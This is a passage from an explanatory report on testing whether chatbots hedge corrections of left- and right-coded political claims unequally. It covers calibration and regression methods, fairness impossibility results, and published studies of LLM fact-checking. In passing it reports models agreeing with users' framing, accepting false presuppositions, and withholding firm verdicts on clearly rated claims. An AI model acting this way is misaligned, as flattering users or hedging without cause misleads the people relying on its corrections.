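The six-claim example has mean values of 0.70 on the left and 0.85 on the right. For claims that the chatbot corrects with a confidence of 0.80, the formula gives

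- left-coded: 0.70 + 0.7 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.77
- right-coded: 0.85 + 0.7 × (0.80 − 0.85) = 0.815.

At every level of confidence, the right-coded claims are 0.045 more certainly false than the left-coded ones, so the chatbot looks lenient to the right although it treats both sides alike. This spurious gap equals (1 − ρ)Δ, here 0.3 × 0.15, where Δ is again the difference between the two sides' mean E.

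A regression with an accurate reference would show no partisan skew in this chatbot. Noise in the reference, however, biases the regression but not the calibration gap, because errors in E average out among claims with equal confidence. If the reference's reliability, r, were also 0.7, the regression would give the same fair chatbot an adjusted gap of −0.045, making it look harsh on right-coded claims.

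With both kinds of noise, the two tests can disagree about a chatbot that does have a tilt. If B made random errors with ρ = 0.7, its calibration gap would be

(1 − ρ)Δ + ρd = 0.045 − 0.035 = +0.01,

which suggests slight leniency to the right. The regression would give −0.05 − 0.045 = −0.095, nearly twice the true tilt. Dividing the calibration gap by ρ puts it on the same scale as the adjusted gap and gives about +0.014, so the true value of −0.05 lies between the two results. The deviation gap, which uses only averages, would be about −0.05.

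Averaging several replies per claim reduces the false calibration gap. If all the error came from random variation in wording, averaging four replies would raise ρ from 0.7 to about 0.9 and cut the gap from 0.045 to about 0.015. Averaging cannot remove errors that recur in every reply, such as those caused by wrong information about one study.

### Reverse regression in pay disputes

Economists debated the same conflict over pay discrimination in the early 1980s. The usual regression compares the pay of equally qualified men and women, while a reverse regression compares the qualifications of men and women who earn the same. If employers favour men, we would expect men to earn more than equally qualified women and to be less qualified than equally paid women.

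Direct and reverse regression often give contradictory results. *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (Goldberger, 1984) describes a study of 272 faculty members at the University of Illinois. Men earned about $2,000 a year more than women with the same number of publications, which suggests discrimination against women. But women had published about two fewer articles per five years than men on the same salary, which suggests discrimination against men. *Reverse Regression, Fairness, and Employment Discrimination* (Conway and Roberts, 1983) studies 274 employees of a Chicago bank. Goldberger calculates that men were overpaid by about 16% according to its direct regression and about 3% according to its reverse regression.

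Supporters of reverse regression argued that recorded qualifications measure productivity imperfectly, so the usual method overstates discrimination. Goldberger compared two explanations for why the measure is imperfect and showed that whether the usual method overstates discrimination depends on the explanation.

In the first case, the recorded qualification is a noisy measure of the true one, and the employer pays according to the true one. If men are better qualified on average, the direct regression overstates discrimination against women. The reverse regression understates it, unless pay contains no random variation, in which case the estimate is correct. The equivalent for chatbots is that the reference is noisy and the chatbot responds to the true strength of the evidence.

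In the second explanation, the employer starts from the recorded qualification and adds other information that favours neither sex on average. The direct regression is then correct, while the reverse regression understates discrimination and can get its direction wrong. A chatbot would fit this description if it started from the fact-checkers' judgement and adjusted it using reports found online, with no tendency to help either party. Williams writes in her lecture notes that neither regression is more correct in principle without knowledge of how the data arose.

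Goldberger also proposed a check for cases with several qualifications. Only one of the models he examined justifies reverse regression in such cases. In that model, each qualification is a separate, imperfect sign of the employer's overall judgement of a worker, so every qualification should imply the same amount of discrimination. The bank's data passed a statistical test of this prediction, but a national sample clearly failed it. Green and Ferber applied the method to faculty salaries at a large university in *Employment Discrimination* (1984) and got 11 estimates that were statistically inconsistent with one another.

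A tester with several references could run a similar check by calculating the calibration gap separately against fact-checkers, economists and a balanced panel, then dividing each gap by the slope of that reference's E on the chatbot's confidence. Large differences between the results would be a reason to distrust the test. Agreement would be weaker evidence in its favor. Goldberger showed that random variation in pay biases all the estimates equally, and random errors in a chatbot's replies would do the same.

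Conway and Roberts also made an ethical argument, that differences in qualifications at equal pay matter however they arise. This argument has some force for chatbots, because users see the wording of a reply but not E. In the example with ρ = 0.7, a correction with a confidence of 0.80 is slightly too soft for the average right-coded claim and slightly too firm for the average left-coded one. Readers who take the wording literally will trust the first claim slightly too much and the second slightly too little. This is a defect in the replies, even if it is not evidence that the chatbot favours the right.

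### Proofs that the tests conflict

A similar dispute later arose over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The tool's defenders replied that it was calibrated, since Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, supports both observations.

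Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are nearly unavoidable. Applied to claims, their three conditions are:

- **Calibration within groups:** on each side, about 80% of the claims that the chatbot calls false with 80% confidence are false, and the same holds at other levels.
- **Balance for false claims:** the chatbot's average confidence that a claim is false is the same for false left-coded and false right-coded claims.
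- **Balance for true claims:** the same average is equal for true left-coded and true right-coded claims.

All three conditions can hold only if the chatbot has enough information to classify every claim perfectly, or if the base rate, meaning the share of claims that are false, is the same on both sides. The proof applies to any method of producing the scores, including one that isn't given the group each case belongs to. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only if one of these two exceptions approximately holds.

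Chouldechova proved a related result for yes-or-no verdicts. Let p be the share of claims that are false, and let PPV be the share of the chatbot's "false" verdicts that are correct. FPR is the share of true claims that it wrongly calls false, and FNR is the share of false claims that it fails to call false. These four quantities always satisfy

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose that 60% of the left-coded claims in a test and 80% of the right-coded ones are false. On both sides, 90% of the chatbot's "false" verdicts are correct, and it misses 20% of false claims. The formula then gives

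- left-coded: 1.5 × 0.111 × 0.8 ≈ 0.13
- right-coded: 4 × 0.111 × 0.8 ≈ 0.36.

The chatbot calls 13% of true left-coded claims false, compared with 36% of true right-coded ones. A conservative could fairly complain about the 36% rate, and the developer could fairly reply that a "false" verdict is equally likely to be correct for left-coded and right-coded claims.

*Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that when verdicts are equally reliable for left-coded and right-coded claims, one error rate can also be equal across the two groups, as in this example, but usually not both. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) adds that this conflict disappears if the method never produces a false positive, which here would mean never calling a true claim false.

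For graded references, the false calibration gap of (1 − ρ)Δ is zero when the chatbot's confidence contains no random error (ρ = 1) or when left-coded and right-coded claims have the same mean E (Δ = 0).

Someone testing a chatbot can choose the claims, whereas courts cannot choose their defendants' base rates. Using samples with equal shares of false claims on each side, or equal mean E in a graded test, would largely remove the conflict. Copying claims from fact-checkers' archives would not guarantee this balance. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) collected 137,393 claims with clear ratings from around the world. Overall, 91% were false, but the share could differ between left-coded and right-coded claims.

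Matching left-coded and right-coded claims on a noisy E can also leave the two groups with different true averages. If right-coded claims are generally better refuted, one with an unusually low E probably got that rating partly by chance. The tester should therefore collect new ratings for the matched claims and check whether the averages still differ.

When the averages differ, regression with a precise reference is the better test of whether a chatbot treats equally well-refuted claims alike, while calibration is the better test of whether the same wording reflects equally strong evidence for both sides. A tester should choose the main test before seeing the results, since a developer or critic could otherwise report whichever gap was more convenient.

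### How well calibrated chatbots are

The recent studies described here measure chatbots' calibration on many kinds of question but do not divide claims by party. In these studies, calibration errors are often much larger than the partisan tilts in the examples above.

Models are overconfident on several fact-checking benchmarks. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge claims and state their confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE), out of 100 points, was 23.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of scientific claims and 39.4 for GPT-4o-mini on claims that require several steps of reasoning. The researchers reduced these errors to 12.9 and 20.8 by combining two other signals that ordinary users don't see: the probability the model assigned internally to "true" and "false", and how consistent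 its explanations remained when it had to assume each answer in turn.

Larger models can be too cautious. Qazi and colleagues tested nine older models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages and counted any reply with a word such as "probably" as no verdict. The smallest Llama model gave a firm verdict on up to 88% of claims, but only about 60% of those verdicts were correct. GPT-4o was correct in up to 89% of its firm verdicts, but in some cases it gave one on fewer than 40% of claims. The researchers had excluded claims with intermediate ratings such as "partially true", so much of this caution was unnecessary by the fact-checkers' standard.

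The study also compared two groups of claims, using a design that a test of partisan skew could copy. It used 1,000 claims about the Global North and 1,000 about the Global South, with true and false claims balanced in each group. The larger GPT, Llama and Mixtral models gave 22% to 28% fewer firm verdicts on claims about the South. But when GPT-4o did give a firm verdict, its accuracy was only 3.9% lower for the South, a difference that was not statistically significant.

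Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. The questions covered subjects such as arithmetic and spatial puzzles, so the results may not apply to political corrections.

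A single model's calibration can change greatly with the questions. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), the stated confidence of a small Llama model had an expected calibration error of 0.113 on trivia and 0.499 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. If the two parties' claims differ in subject or style, a calibration gap between them could reflect that difference rather than partisan skew.

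*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) is the closest study to a comparison with graded expert confidence. It took 300 statements from the IPCC's climate reports, removed the experts' confidence labels, and asked models to guess them. The study scored the labels from 0 for low confidence to 3 for very high.

| Model or group | Correct labels | Average error (positive = overconfident) |
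|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 89.3% | +0.030 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | +0.066 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | +0.283 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2% | +0.444 |
| Non-expert people | 36.2% | – |

Nearly all the models were overconfident on average, and giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more time to reason made it more overconfident. Search helped greatly, though it may have led the model to the IPCC reports that contain the labels. The test measures how well a model can guess the experts' confidence, which may differ from the confidence it expresses when it corrects a user.

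Lacombe and colleagues found that models overestimated confidence most for statements in the low and medium categories. Random guessing would produce some of this pattern, because a wrong guess about a statement at the bottom of the scale can only be too high. The earlier study *ClimateX* (2023) found that confidence was underestimated at the top of the scale. Without examples, GPT-4 gave very-high-confidence statements an average score of 1.80 instead of the correct 3, barely above the 1.76 it gave high-confidence statements. However, random guessing does not explain the positive average errors in the table, because guesses spread evenly across the four labels would have averaged about zero error on those statements.

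A chatbot may also fail to put a known probability into suitable words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of numbers representing a prediction and had them choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when asked again, but their choices often did not follow the order of the probabilities. Stating the key figures directly did not solve the problem. The subject, such as cancer or restaurant recommendations, also affected the wording, so political topics might affect it too.

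Correcting miscalibration can make confidence less informative. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had models rate texts on scales such as politeness and state the probability that each rating was within a set distance of the human rating. GPT-5-mini's ratings ranked the texts best, but its stated confidence had an average error of 0.466. Standard statistical corrections often cut models' errors from above 0.4 to below 0.03, largely by moving every confidence score close to the average accuracy. Like C, a chatbot corrected this way would be well calibrated overall but have little ability to distinguish strong evidence from weak.

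### Small bins and missing probabilities

Dividing claims by both party and confidence quickly leaves too few in each group. Suppose a bin contains 20 claims from each side, and the reference has only a true or false label for each. If 80% are false on both sides, the 95% margin of error for the calibration gap in that bin is about ±0.25. Detecting a gap of 0.05 four times out of five would require about 1,000 claims per side in that bin alone. A graded reference helps because E usually varies less than binary labels do. If the standard deviation of the errors within the bin were 0.10, about 63 claims per side would be enough to detect the same gap.

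Small bins also inflate ECE because ECE ignores the sign of each error, so chance errors don't cancel out. In a bin where 80% of claims should be false, a perfectly calibrated chatbot would have an average ECE of about 0.07 with 20 claims and 0.04 with 80. The side with fewer claims would therefore look worse calibrated.

Some bins may contain almost no claims. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Wider bins would hold more claims but would mix different levels of confidence. A tester can instead regress E on confidence and party, which uses every claim but usually assumes a straight-line relation. If the chatbot never corrects the two sides' claims with similar confidence, neither method can compare them soundly.

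Many references, such as PolitiFact's grades, don't provide probabilities, so the apparent level of overconfidence depends on how the tester converts them to E. The gap between the sides depends somewhat less on the conversion. If the conversion made every E too low by 0.10, both sides' errors would rise by 0.10 and the gap would stay the same. But if it squeezed the values into half their proper range, the gap would shrink by half.

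A tester who has only grades can still compare how the two groups of claims rank. Suppose that, among claims corrected with similar confidence, a larger share of right-coded than left-coded claims is rated False or worse, and the same is true at every other cut-off on the scale. Any conversion to numbers that keeps the grades in order will then give the right-coded claims a higher average E. If the direction changes between cut-offs, which group has the higher average depends on the numbers the tester assigned.

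Experts who state probabilities may be miscalibrated. Suppose a panel considers each claim in a set 80% likely to be false, and 90% of them turn out to be false. A chatbot that matches the panel will be underconfident. The tester can detect this only for claims that later evidence settles, such as predictions about inflation or election results.

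## What studies of chatbots have found

Existing studies of chatbots each make only part of the comparison between hedging and expert confidence. Studies of real claims mostly report raw differences or overall accuracy. Experiments that control the facts can rule out more explanations, but they use more artificial questions.

### Verdicts on posts and political statements

The largest study, by Renault and colleagues, covers the 1.67 million fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity in 2025. It found that both bots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. This gap in verdicts does not account for how false the posts were or how firmly the bots worded their replies.

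The data have some advantages over a laboratory test. Renault and colleagues found that the most common message to Grok was "@grok is this true?", so differences in how users phrased their requests probably explain little of the gap. Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Since the same pattern appeared with both audiences, one party's choice of posts can't easily explain all of it. But users from both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts and may have picked the most doubtful ones, and the two bots could also share a partisan lean.

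The researchers checked the bots' accuracy by comparing their ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, so Grok's rate was 85% of the human rate. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, at rates not significantly different from the human one. Testers often use the developer versions, so they may be measuring a different product from the one the public sees.

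These agreement rates do not show whether a partisan gap remains after accounting for the evidence, because they combine posts from both parties and ignore the direction of the errors. Suppose the sample had 50 posts from each party, and a bot agreed with the fact-checkers on 28 from each. If it was harsher than the fact-checkers on the other 22 Republican posts and more lenient on the other 22 Democratic posts, its agreement rate would be 56% for both parties despite a large tilt. A bot that made the same number of errors in random directions would have the same rate.

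The sample is also too small to detect a modest difference. If a bot agreed with the fact-checkers on about 55% of 50 posts from each side, the margin of error for the difference between the parties would be about ±20 percentage points. Measuring a gap in hedging after accounting for the evidence would require data that agreement rates don't include: the fact-checkers' confidence in each verdict and a hedging score for each reply.

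The two bots also often disagreed with each other. On posts that both rated, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. At least one must have been wrong in those cases, so a finding about one bot's tilt might not apply to the other.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on a much larger sample of 6,137 claims that PolitiFact's professional fact-checkers had rated between 2007 and October 2024. The models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Each model saw the claim and the name of its source, and chose one of PolitiFact's six grades or "Not Enough Information".

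The researchers scored the answers with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each of the six grades, it combines how often the model was right when it gave that grade with how often it gave that grade to claims that deserved it. It then averages the six results, so rare grades count as much as common ones.

Without help, the standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained just 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models much more, adding 0.50 to GPT-4o's score, but Google's models did worse with search. Giving the models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, including the verdicts, worked best and raised GPT-4o's score from 0.27 to 0.90.

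The main results do not break these errors down by party, so the study measures none of the four gaps. Even a separate F1 score for each party would be a poor measure of skew, because F1 ignores the direction and size of an error. If PolitiFact rates a claim False, a model's rating of Mostly False is too soft and Pants on Fire is too harsh, but F1 counts both as equally wrong. A tester could number the grades, subtract PolitiFact's number from the model's, and compare the average difference for each party. The researchers recorded the source of every claim and released their data, so this should be possible.

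The result would still need careful interpretation, because the models knew who had made each claim and a gap could come from the speaker's name rather than the claim. PolitiFact's grades also measure accuracy, not confidence. OpenAI's search models linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim in 44% to 59% of their answers, so some of their agreement with PolitiFact may have come from looking up its verdict. The "Not Enough Information" answers might be more useful. If, among claims with the same PolitiFact grade, models chose that option more often for one side's claims, the difference would be a crude measure of the gap in hedging after adjusting for accuracy.

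DeVerna and colleagues found that OpenAI's search models tended to cite left-leaning websites with high reliability ratings. They measured each site's lean by which party's supporters had shared it on Twitter. The pattern remained when they excluded PolitiFact, the most cited site. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, nearly 99% of the cited sources counted as generally credible.

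A chatbot could cite outlets with mostly Democratic readers and still correct both sides' claims as firmly as the evidence warrants. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the lean in sources could come from the models, from their search systems, or from a link between accuracy and political leaning in the wider supply of information. They cite the 2024 study by Suyash Fulay and colleagues for the last possibility. That study found that reward models trained on truthfulness leaned left. Reward models score replies during a chatbot's training and do not talk to users, so the finding is at best indirect evidence about how today's chatbots word their corrections.

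### Changing the words but not the facts

Researchers can avoid measuring the strength of the evidence by comparing two versions of the same claim. Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) did this with German claims in *PolBiX*. They replaced words with euphemisms, which sound milder, or dysphemisms, which sound harsher, so that each pair had the same factual content but a different political connotation. An invented English example is "The government spent $2 billion on tax relief" and "The government spent $2 billion on tax giveaways". Six models then judged whether each claim was true or false.

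Judgemental words affected the verdicts more than political leaning did. A few models showed signs of political bias, and telling them to be objective did not reduce it.

This comparison adjusts for the evidence, which is the same for both versions, so E cannot explain a difference in verdicts. But it measures only the effect of wording. A model that judges "tax relief" and "tax giveaways" alike may still hedge more on false claims about taxes than on equally false claims about immigration. True-or-false verdicts also don't show changes in hedging that leave the verdict the same.

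The result is another sign that loaded language can create a raw gap by itself if one party's claims contain more of it. Researchers could remove this effect by rewriting every claim in neutral words before the test, and measure it by comparing the results with those for the original wording.

### False assumptions about German parties

Users often ask chatbots questions that take a false claim for granted. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) tested how models respond to such questions in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*. They took 38 policy statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting guide in which parties record their official positions, and wrote questions that assumed the opposite of a party's position. One question was whether voters resented that the far-right AfD did not favour permanent border controls between EU countries, although it does.

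The researchers asked GPT-4o and two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 882 of these loaded questions three times each. Seven annotators then judged whether each reply rejected the false assumption, accepted it or was too vague to classify. GPT-4o rejected it in 38.1% of replies, Llama in 20.7% and Mistral in 10.4%.

GPT-4o's rejection rates varied greatly by party. To find out why, the researchers also asked it directly about each position six times, wording the question so that "yes" was correct three times and "no" was correct three times. They counted its knowledge as strong if all six answers were right. The table below includes the shares of questions with strong knowledge, calculated from the paper's percentages.

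| Party in the question | Replies rejecting the false assumption | Questions on which GPT-4o had strong knowledge | All three replies rejected it, given strong knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 60.5% | 69% | 56.9% |
| Die Linke (left) | 39.9% | 49% | 51.9% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 26.0% | 31% | 50.0% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 26.1% | 26% | 46.3% |

The raw gap between the AfD and the SPD is more than 34 points, but the gap in complete rejections is 7 points among questions on which GPT-4o had strong knowledge. Much of the raw gap therefore seems to come from GPT-4o's better knowledge of the AfD's positions.

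The published figures imply that GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in all three replies for about 44% of AfD questions and 19% of SPD questions, a gap of 25 points. If GPT-4o had had information about the SPD's positions as good as its information about the AfD's, and had otherwise behaved the same way, the SPD figure would have been about 37%, leaving a gap of about 7 points.

That remainder is uncertain. Each position appeared in six questions with different verbs, so the replies are closely related, and the strong-knowledge questions cover only about 24 AfD positions and 11 SPD ones. Lachenmaier and colleagues see signs of a general tendency to reject false assumptions about the AfD, because GPT-4o did so fairly often even when its knowledge was weak. But its weak-knowledge questions about the AfD cover only about four positions. The researchers leave open whether the pattern reflects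 political bias or a habit of challenging people on controversial subjects. The other models did not clearly show the same pattern. Llama rejected false assumptions about Die Linke most often, at 28.6%, compared with 24.1% for the AfD.

Adjusting for a model's knowledge is also different from adjusting for the strength of the evidence. The parties had published all these positions, so E was close to 1 for every false assumption. A model with less knowledge of one party's platform will correct errors about that party less often, which is a defect even if no political preference causes it.

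It's unclear which party a firmer correction helps. The questions were about parties and did not come from their supporters, so they aren't left-coded or right-coded in the usual sense. When GPT-4o corrects a false statement about the AfD's platform, the user learns what the AfD supports, so more frequent corrections could make the party's positions better known. Frequent errors about the SPD's platform could mislead the SPD's own supporters.

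GPT-4o also tended to agree with the user. It answered 89.5% of the direct questions correctly when the right answer was "yes" but only 63.6% when it was "no". Testers can avoid confusing this tendency with partisan skew by using, for each party, as many questions with the right answer "yes" as with "no".

In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, the same research group (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) also tested false assumptions about events. They asked the three models 1,104 questions that placed a politician at another party's conference. One asked whether the audience applauded after Lars Klingbeil, a leader of the SPD, spoke at the CDU's conference, though he gave no such speech. GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in 84.1% of its replies, Llama in 15.6% and Mistral in 2.4%.

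GPT-4o's success depended on how close the two parties were.

| Politician's party and host party | GPT-4o replies that rejected the false assumption |
|---|---|
| CDU and AfD | 91.7% |
| Die Linke and AfD | 91.4% |
| SPD and CDU | 83.4% |
| SPD and Die Linke | 69.7% |

Plausibility explains the difference between the first and last rows better than a tendency to correct errors about the right but not the left. A visit from a neighbouring party is easier to believe than one from a bitter opponent. GPT-4o also rejected 94.3% of assumptions about unlikely activities, such as karaoke, but only 73.7% of those about likely ones, such as speeches. All the events were false, but the party pairings differed in how easy that was to recognise.

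These figures are raw gaps between pairs of parties, with no left-right direction. To find a partisan gap, a tester would need to compare equally plausible pairs. The AfD and Die Linke could be a suitable pair, since each is an unlikely guest at the other's conference. Sieker and colleagues asked about visits in both directions but combined the results.

### Certainty when the evidence is incomplete

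The studies of loaded questions record whether a model rejected a falsehood but not how firmly it did so. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, come closer to testing whether a model's certainty follows the evidence. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash about the positions of seven German and eight Dutch parties in the two countries' 2025 elections. They gave the model a short passage of evidence with each question, and in some tests they altered the passage.

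The researchers removed the relevant passage in one condition, rewrote it to be vague in another, and added a contradictory passage in a third. Because they controlled what the evidence supported, they knew how certain a good answer should be and didn't need fact-checkers or an expert panel to supply E. A panel of three smaller models then judged whether each reply took a definite position, expressed doubt, admitted the limits of the evidence or used outside knowledge. A definite answer earned credit when the evidence was clear but lost credit when the evidence was missing.

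With clear evidence, the models averaged 97%, and the German parties' scores ranged only from 94% to 99%. The average fell to 86% when the evidence was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when it was contradictory, and the differences between parties grew. Across the conditions, the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring German parties averaged 4.7 points for GPT-5.4, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. The largest gap appeared when Qwen received no relevant evidence and scored 28 points lower on Die Linke than on the other parties.

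Of these results, this is the closest to a deviation gap, because the score measures how far a reply departs from what the evidence warrants. But the spread also includes accuracy and neutrality of tone, and it is always positive, so it doesn't show which party does worst. Chance alone also produces some spread. If a neutral model passed one of the yes-or-no checks 85% of the time for each of seven parties, with 38 statements per party, the gap between the highest and lowest party would average about 16 points. Combining many checks reduces these chance differences, so Qwen's 28-point gap is probably not just noise, but spreads of a few points may be.

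Qwen treated the Dutch Socialist Party and the far-right PVV much as it had treated Die Linke, so the pattern does not fit a simple left-right tilt. Peters and colleagues conclude that the disparities depended more on the particular party than on ideology, and suggest that the models had stronger prior beliefs about some parties than others.

The low score for Die Linke also depends on what counts as evidence. When Qwen lacked evidence, its replies usually acknowledged this and then gave an answer from memory, particularly about Die Linke. These answers matched the party's real position 79% of the time, compared with 93% for Claude's answers from memory. The scoring treats such answers as overconfident because the supplied evidence did not support them. A tester who also counted the model's background knowledge as evidence would find a smaller error. Users might find these answers helpful,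 especially if the chatbot explained where they came from.

In a further test to isolate the effect of a party's name, the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Party A" and left the evidence unchanged. When the evidence was vague, this slightly improved accuracy and calibration for most parties, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen did worse on BSW, a new German party. The clearest effect was on tone. Models tended to soften the parties' language when the real names were shown, and the AfD gained most when its name was removed. Random variation between runs could explain some of the small changes, but any systematic difference must come from the name.

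The benchmark is also limited because the researchers did not validate its judging models against human ratings. Its questions are about what a party believes, so a chatbot can answer them perfectly without correcting any of that party's false claims.

### Models and the Clark Center economists

The study closest to the regression of H on E is Gürdal and Torul's *Silicon Experts* (2026), which put 885 propositions from the Clark Center's panels to 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1. Each model had to act as an expert economist, choose one of the panels' five answers, briefly explain its choice and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Gürdal and Torul compared these answers with 45,983 votes by 179 economists.

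An answer counted as correct if it matched the economists' most common vote. The table gives the confidence, accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for the economists and four of the models.

| | Average confidence | Matched the most common vote | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 57.8% | 52.4% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 58.9% | 0.101 |
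| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.4% | 61.2% | 0.192 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.1% | 45.2% | 0.391 |

All 15 models were overconfident on average, but 13 had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the economists. Answers were scored against the panel's majority view, which is a little unfair to the economists because an expert who correctly rejects that view counts as wrong. The figures therefore measure how well a model predicts the majority view, which may differ from the truth when the panel is closely divided.

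More useful for a partisan test is the regression of each model's confidence on the economists' disagreement:

confidence = a + b × (standard deviation of the economists' votes) + error.

Here confidence runs from 0 to 1 and the votes from 1 to 5. A model that responds to expert doubt should have a negative b. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a b of −0.25, so it lowered its confidence by 0.10 when the standard deviation rose by 0.4. Grok 4.1 had a b of −0.07, so it lowered its confidence by only about 0.03 for the same increase.

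Adding a party code would make this close to a regression for the adjusted gap. Without it, an ordinary response to disagreement could look partisan. For example, if the standard deviation were 0.2 lower, on average, for right-coded propositions than for left-coded ones, Claude would be 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 more confident about the right-coded propositions while treating both sides alike. That difference equals the tilt built into chatbot B.

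Disagreement among economists is also an imperfect substitute for E. The standard deviation would be zero if every economist answered "uncertain", just as it would if they all answered "strongly disagree". A model that was rightly hesitant when they were all uncertain would therefore appear to be ignoring a consensus. The Clark Center publishes each economist's vote and confidence, so a tester could calculate E from those instead.

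A model's stated confidence may not match its wording either. The models chose "strongly agree" 0.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% for the economists. Gürdal and Torul used software that measures similarity of meaning to compare the models' written explanations with sample explanations for each of the five answers. On average, this method assigned 22.3% of the probability to "strongly agree". The exact figure depends on the sample explanations and the settings, but the difference suggests that the models' explanations were firmer than their votes. For 12 of the 15 models, stated confidence was not significantly related to how ambiguous the explanation was. A test based on confidence numbers could therefore give a different gap from one based on the words that users read.

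Gürdal and Torul looked for ideological bias towards schools of economic thought rather than political parties. They classed economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution as "freshwater", a tradition that favours markets, and those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as "saltwater", which is more open to government intervention. On the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.8 percentage points more likely to match a freshwater economist, and 1.9 points more likely to match a saltwater economist, than to match one from neither group. GPT-5.2 showed almost no difference between the schools.

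The models' explanations leaned in the opposite direction from their votes. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate three economists, including Daron Acemoglu of MIT and the market-oriented John Cochrane, and selected 346 propositions on which the imitations of Acemoglu and Cochrane clearly disagreed. The explanations of 14 of the 15 models, including Claude, were closer to the imitation of Acemoglu. The imitations may not represent the two men accurately, and one of the tested models wrote them. Even so, the same model can appear to favour either school depending on whether a tester examines its votes or its explanations. This makes it hard to extend the 2024 finding about left-leaning reward models to newer chatbots in general.

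Pairs of models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for pairs of economists, and models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company. Results from several chatbots that show the same partisan gap are therefore not independent confirmations of it.

### Which gaps remain unmeasured

The table lists the comparison that each study makes and the gap that comes closest to it.

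| Study | Models | Reference | Comparison | Nearest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | Grok and Perplexity bots, 2025 | Fact-checkers, for 100 posts | Posts rated inaccurate, by author's party | Raw, in verdicts |
| DeVerna and colleagues | 15 models from 2024–25 | PolitiFact grades | Accuracy, all claims together | None |
| Jakob and colleagues | Six models | Same facts in both versions | Verdicts on different political wordings | Adjusted, for wording only |
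| Lachenmaier and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Parties' official positions | False assumptions rejected, by party discussed | Raw, with a partial adjustment for knowledge |
| Sieker and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Events known to be false | False assumptions rejected, by pair of parties | Raw, with no left-right direction |
| Peters and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6 Flash | Evidence controlled by the researchers | Fit between reply and evidence, by party | Deviation, with no left-right direction |
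| Gürdal and Torul | 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 | Economists' votes | Confidence against accuracy and expert disagreement | Calibration, not split by party |

None of these studies measured the gap in hedging between left-coded and right-coded claims after adjusting for the evidence, and no known study has. They did not measure the gap in calibration between the two sides' claims either. It is also unknown whether either gap would keep its sign if the tester switched to a reference that leaned the opposite way.

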